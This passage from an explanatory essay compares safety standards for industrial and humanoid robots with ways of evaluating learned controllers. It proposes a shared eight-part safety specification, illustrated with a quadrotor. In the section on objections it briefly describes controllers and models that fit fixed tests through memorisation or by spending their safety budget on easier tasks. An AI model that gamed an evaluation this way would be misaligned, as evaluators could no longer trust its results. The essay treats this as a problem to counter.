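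An application fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit. The pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of their answers, so about three-quarters of them felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of the 2016 limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. ISO began work on a successor in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body.

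A limit in newtons also depends on the measuring device. Engineers use a fixed device with a spring that imitates the body part. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) adjusts the limit so that the device absorbs the same energy $E$ as the body part could tolerate, counted from the force $F_D$ at which the robot detects contact. For a device of stiffness $k$, the permitted reading works out as

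$$F=\sqrt{F_D^2+2kE}.$$

If the robot detects contact at 50 newtons and the permitted energy is 0.4 joules, the force limit is 250 newtons on a device with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, but 150 newtons on one with a stiffness of 25. Laboratories therefore need a common method as well as common limits. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes a service that tests the robot, tool and workpiece together using ISO's 2023 measurement method.

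Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. Suppose the moving parts of an arm have an effective mass $m$ of 5 kilograms and strike a fixed device with a stiffness $k$ of 75 newtons per millimetre at speed $v$. If the motors add no force, the peak force is $v\sqrt{mk}$. At 0.46 metres per second, it reaches the 280-newton limit for a hand. A monitor that stops the arm before it exceeds this speed enforces the limit, whatever the controller commands.

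### How often a safety function may fail

The speed monitor can itself break. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, therefore grades each safety function by its performance level, which corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could leave the function unable to protect anyone, whether or not an injury follows. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* explains the scale, which runs from a, the least reliable, to e:

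| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. For robots that work by limiting contact force, the 2017 DGUV guide calls for level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

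Engineers calculate such figures. ISO (2023) bases the level on the system's architecture, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, how many faults its self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable several parts at once. As a simplified example, a monitor whose parts fail dangerously once in 100 years has a dangerous failure rate of $1.1\times10^{-6}$ per hour, just too high for level d. If self-tests catch 90% of those faults in time and stop the robot, the rate of undetected dangerous failures falls to $1.1\times10^{-7}$ per hour.

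No comparable calculation exists for the errors of a neural network. Its weights do not wear out like a relay, and most of its errors come from situations that its training did not prepare it for. Without a proof, the main evidence is testing. For a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the zero-failure bound gives the number of clean hours $T$ needed to support a limit with 95% confidence:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad T\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

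Supporting a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, a single robot would need about 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would need about four months. If the developers retrained the network halfway through, the earlier hours would be evidence about a different controller.

### What these standards leave out

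Performance levels describe the reliability of protective functions, and contact limits deal with injury, but neither measures whether a learned controller chooses sensible movements. If a network commanded a dangerous speed a thousand times an hour and the monitor stopped the arm every time, the installation could still meet its contact limits while getting little work done.

The DGUV guide goes further and excludes from the test any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function. Engineers must either switch the limit off or assume the highest speed and force the robot can reach. If a network has learned never to move the robot faster than 0.2 metres per second but the monitor permits 0.46, engineers must assume 0.46. The test works equally well for learned and traditional controllers, but only because it does not measure the differences between them.

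This separation also requires a safe way to stop. An arm can usually brake and hold its position, whereas a walking robot that loses power falls over. BSI, the British standards body, says in a proposal for a new standard that existing ones do not address the hazards of actively balancing industrial robots, which factories and warehouses already use. ISO is developing the proposed standard as ISO 25785-1. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, several stages from publication. The first part covers only the robots, and a second will cover their applications. In January 2026, European standards bodies began a parallel project to adopt the first part, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

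The draft excludes flying robots, and so does ISO 10218-2, according to ISO's summary of its scope (2025). Neither therefore covers a learned controller for a drone.

ISO 18646-5, a standard published in 2026, gives methods for measuring how well legged robots walk, but it is not intended for verifying or validating safety (ISO, 2026). The final draft also let users choose which kinds of performance to test.

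China may introduce more standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write these standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on proposals for mandatory standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. These are still plans, so they do not yet settle how to score a controller.

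### Eight parts of a usable definition

A definition for comparing controllers would have to cover the behaviour that industrial standards leave out. Judging by where existing benchmarks disagree, it must specify eight things.

The system boundary determines what counts as the controller. A network with a safety filter is a different system from the network alone, and the program that estimates the robot's position may or may not be part of the controller. The boundary also has to cover changes over time. Brunke and colleagues distinguish robust control, which keeps the controller fixed after design, from adaptive control, which adjusts it as the robot runs. An adaptive controller may behave differently after an hour of flight than it did at take-off.

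Operating conditions include the task, the starting states, the surroundings and the length of an episode. The disturbance set includes the errors and outside forces the controller must withstand, and how quickly they may change. Both need a range, because a proof covers every case in a range. They also need a probability distribution, because an average or a failure rate is undefined until someone specifies how often each case occurs.

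The property is the condition that should hold, such as staying inside a region or settling at a target. Aggregation is the rule for combining many moments and episodes into one result, which can be a guarantee, a probability per episode, an average or a rate per hour. Severity distinguishes a harmless violation from a crash. The contact limits account for severity by allowing more than three times as much clamping force on a thigh as on a face.

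A shared definition would also have to specify which models, data and sensors each designer may use, and how many tuning attempts and how much computing time each gets, because unequal access can decide which controller wins. Finally, it would have to specify what evidence is required: a proof, a number of simulated episodes, flights on a real robot, or a combination.

### A worked specification for the two-dimensional quadrotor

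The table fills in all eight parts for a drone that must fly to a point and hover there. The numbers are illustrative, and no standards body or research group has adopted them.

| Part | Illustrative specification |
|---|---|
| system boundary | everything between the position measurements and the thrust commands, including any safety filter; it may adapt during an episode but must reset afterwards |
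| operating conditions | hover at $x=0$, $z=2$ m for the rest of a 20-second episode; start within 0.5 m of that point in each direction, at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and 10° of pitch; walls at $x=\pm2$ m, floor at 0 m, ceiling at 4 m |
| disturbance set | mass 0.9–1.2 kg (nominally 1 kg); resistance to turning within 20% of nominal; each propeller pair delivers 90–100% of the commanded thrust, up to a nominal 10 N; sideways wind force up to 0.5 N; delay up to 20 ms; position error up to 1 cm |
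| property | stay at least 0.5 m from every surface throughout; from 5 seconds onwards, stay within 25 cm of the hover point |
| aggregation | classify each whole episode by its worst event |
| severity | serious: touching a surface, in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes; minor: any other breach of the property, in at most 1 in 100 |
| information allowed | the equations, nominal values and disturbance ranges; 200 million simulated steps; 100 tuning attempts; 50 measurements a second; 5 ms of computing per command on a named onboard computer |
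| evidence required | a proof for every case in the ranges, or 2,995 random simulated episodes with no serious event and at most 20 minor ones; in either case, 299 real flights with no serious event |

For the random episodes, the test draws starting states and physical properties evenly from their ranges, and draws a new wind force every half-second. A proof has to cover every wind pattern within 0.5 newtons, including one timed to do the most harm. Tests on a real drone are possible because, as Yuan and colleagues note, its four motors can keep it in one vertical plane by balancing out movement in the other directions.

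Small changes to the specification can change whether a controller passes. For example, a simple drone controller might command the thrust needed to lift 1 kilogram, plus 10 newtons for every metre the drone is below its target height. A drone loaded to 1.2 kilograms settles 20 centimetres too low, which meets the 25-centimetre requirement. If its motors also deliver only 90% of the commanded thrust, the controller has to command 13.1 newtons, and the drone settles 33 centimetres too low and fails, although it never comes near a surface. The controller would pass this check if the disturbance set omitted weak motors.

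The evidence is also much weaker than an industrial performance level requires. If twenty-second episodes run back to back, there are 180 an hour, so one serious event in 1,000 episodes is 0.18 an hour, or 180,000 times the upper limit for level d. The two rates count different events, since touching a wall is not the same as losing a protective function, but the comparison shows how far an ordinary research test is from demonstrating the reliability that industry expects. The 299 real flights, about 100 minutes in total, support an even weaker limit of one serious event in 100.

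### The argument for one definition

A specification like this could serve both traditions if four premises hold:

1. Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers are working on the same underlying problem.
2. An observer can judge whether the property holds without knowing how the designer produced the controller.
3. A proof and a test can support the same claim.
4. Someone can fix the conditions, and the information available, before the designers begin.

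The first premise has good support. The notation of Brunke and colleagues describes the dynamics, objective and constraints for both traditions, and designers in either can use the same disturbance set. In robust MPC, for example, an engineer can use the set to calculate how far the real drone might stray from its plan, then tighten the limits on the plan by that amount. A second controller keeps the drone within that distance of the plan, in a region called a "tube". A reinforcement learning researcher could train a controller on drones drawn from the same set.

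The second premise holds for properties visible in the robot's motion, such as touching a wall. It is weaker for whether the robot can still avoid the wall, because judging that requires a model of the brakes or motors. The specification above therefore uses distances rather than membership in a safe set.

For the third premise, a proof that covers every case in the ranges shows that the probability of a violation is zero for any distribution within them. A test with no violations only puts an upper limit on that probability for the distribution tested. Both can therefore support the claim that serious events occur in at most one episode in 1,000. The proof also supports a stronger claim, but it doesn't need a separate definition of safety.

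The fourth premise is mostly a practical matter. Designers can meet much of it, as Kunapuli and colleagues did when they gave two drone controllers the same objective, tuning data and information about the path ahead. However, there is no natural way to equate an hour of an engineer's time with an hour of training, so whoever writes the specification has to choose a conversion that will favour one side or the other.

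### Three objections

One objection is that safety depends on the application, so a general definition must be either vague or wrong. A drone that drifts 25 centimetres may be safe over an empty field but dangerous beside a person's face. Industrial practice supports this objection, since ISO stopped treating collaboration as a property of the robot for the same reason.

Researchers can share the eight parts without using the same numbers. Industrial standards already work this way. They supply common limits, safety functions and measuring methods, and engineers assess the risks of each installation. However, results are comparable only when the filled-in specifications match, so we can infer little about a kitchen robot from a passing score on the quadrotor, and no single number can rank controllers for every use.

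A second objection is that a proof about a mathematical model is a different kind of claim from a failure rate measured over a sample of runs. Listing both in the same column could make a guarantee about an inaccurate model look better than a long record on a real robot.

For the real robot, the two can be connected by an inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\Pr(\text{conditions outside the set})+\Pr(\text{violation inside the set}).$$

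A proof makes the last term zero, leaving only the chance that the robot or its surroundings fall outside the assumptions. Engineers have to bound that chance with measurements. If they measured 299 randomly chosen working situations and all of them met the assumptions, the chance of falling outside them would be at most 1%, by the same bound as for clean flights. Checking an assumption can be faster and safer than a test flight, since weighing a parcel takes seconds and cannot crash the drone. But some assumptions, such as the limit on wind, are as hard to check as the controller's behaviour. A shared definition should therefore require evidence for a proof's assumptions, reported separately from the proof.

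The third objection is that people may design controllers to fit a fixed test. This effect has not been documented for low-level controllers, but related evidence makes it plausible. Fei and colleagues tested models that had partly memorised where objects would be, and Wagner and colleagues trained controllers that used up a larger safety budget on the easier tasks.

Drawing new hidden test cases for each evaluation would make it harder for a controller to pass by memorising particular episodes, and requiring a proof over the whole range would make it impossible. With either remedy, a designer could still build a controller that handles the range's maximum wind force of, say, 0.5 newtons but fails at 0.6. Whether that is a fault depends on how well the range matches real use. Testing beyond the range and reporting where each controller begins to fail would reveal such sudden failures without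 changing the pass mark.

These replies support a shared form of definition more than a shared pass mark. A shared form would let a control engineer and a reinforcement learning researcher test the same claim about the same robot. The people who use the robot or work near it would still decide which numbers are acceptable.

### Why no shared definition has taken hold

Some of the causes are well documented. The two communities developed apart, with different terms and different reliance on prior models.

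The available software reinforced that difference. Yuan and colleagues compared their suite with three other safety-focused suites. All three were built for reinforcement learning and lacked usable equations of motion, and two also did not use the standard Gym interface.

Publication habits, such as testing methods in one-off environments and publishing no code, are partly documented. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with fewer on standards. It is reasonable to infer that these habits persist because journals and conferences reward a new method or theorem more than a careful comparison, but these findings do not establish it.

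The effort of maintaining baselines is another inferred cause. A benchmark for both traditions needs well-tuned versions of LQR, MPC, PPO and several safety filters. The underlying software also keeps changing. The safe-control-gym benchmark alone depends on a physics engine, a library for symbolic equations and the Gym interface, and each update can break a baseline or change its score. Few researchers are expert in all of these methods, and a poorly maintained baseline makes new methods look better than they are.

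Industrial robot makers also have a legal incentive that researchers lack. According to the DGUV guide, a machine that follows the harmonised versions of ISO 10218 is presumed to meet the legal requirements in the European Union. Insurers, regulators and customers then have reason to use the same definitions. Researchers face no such pressure and can invent a safety score that suits their method. This difference may help explain why they have no shared benchmark, but that explanation is an inference, and only the legal rule is documented.
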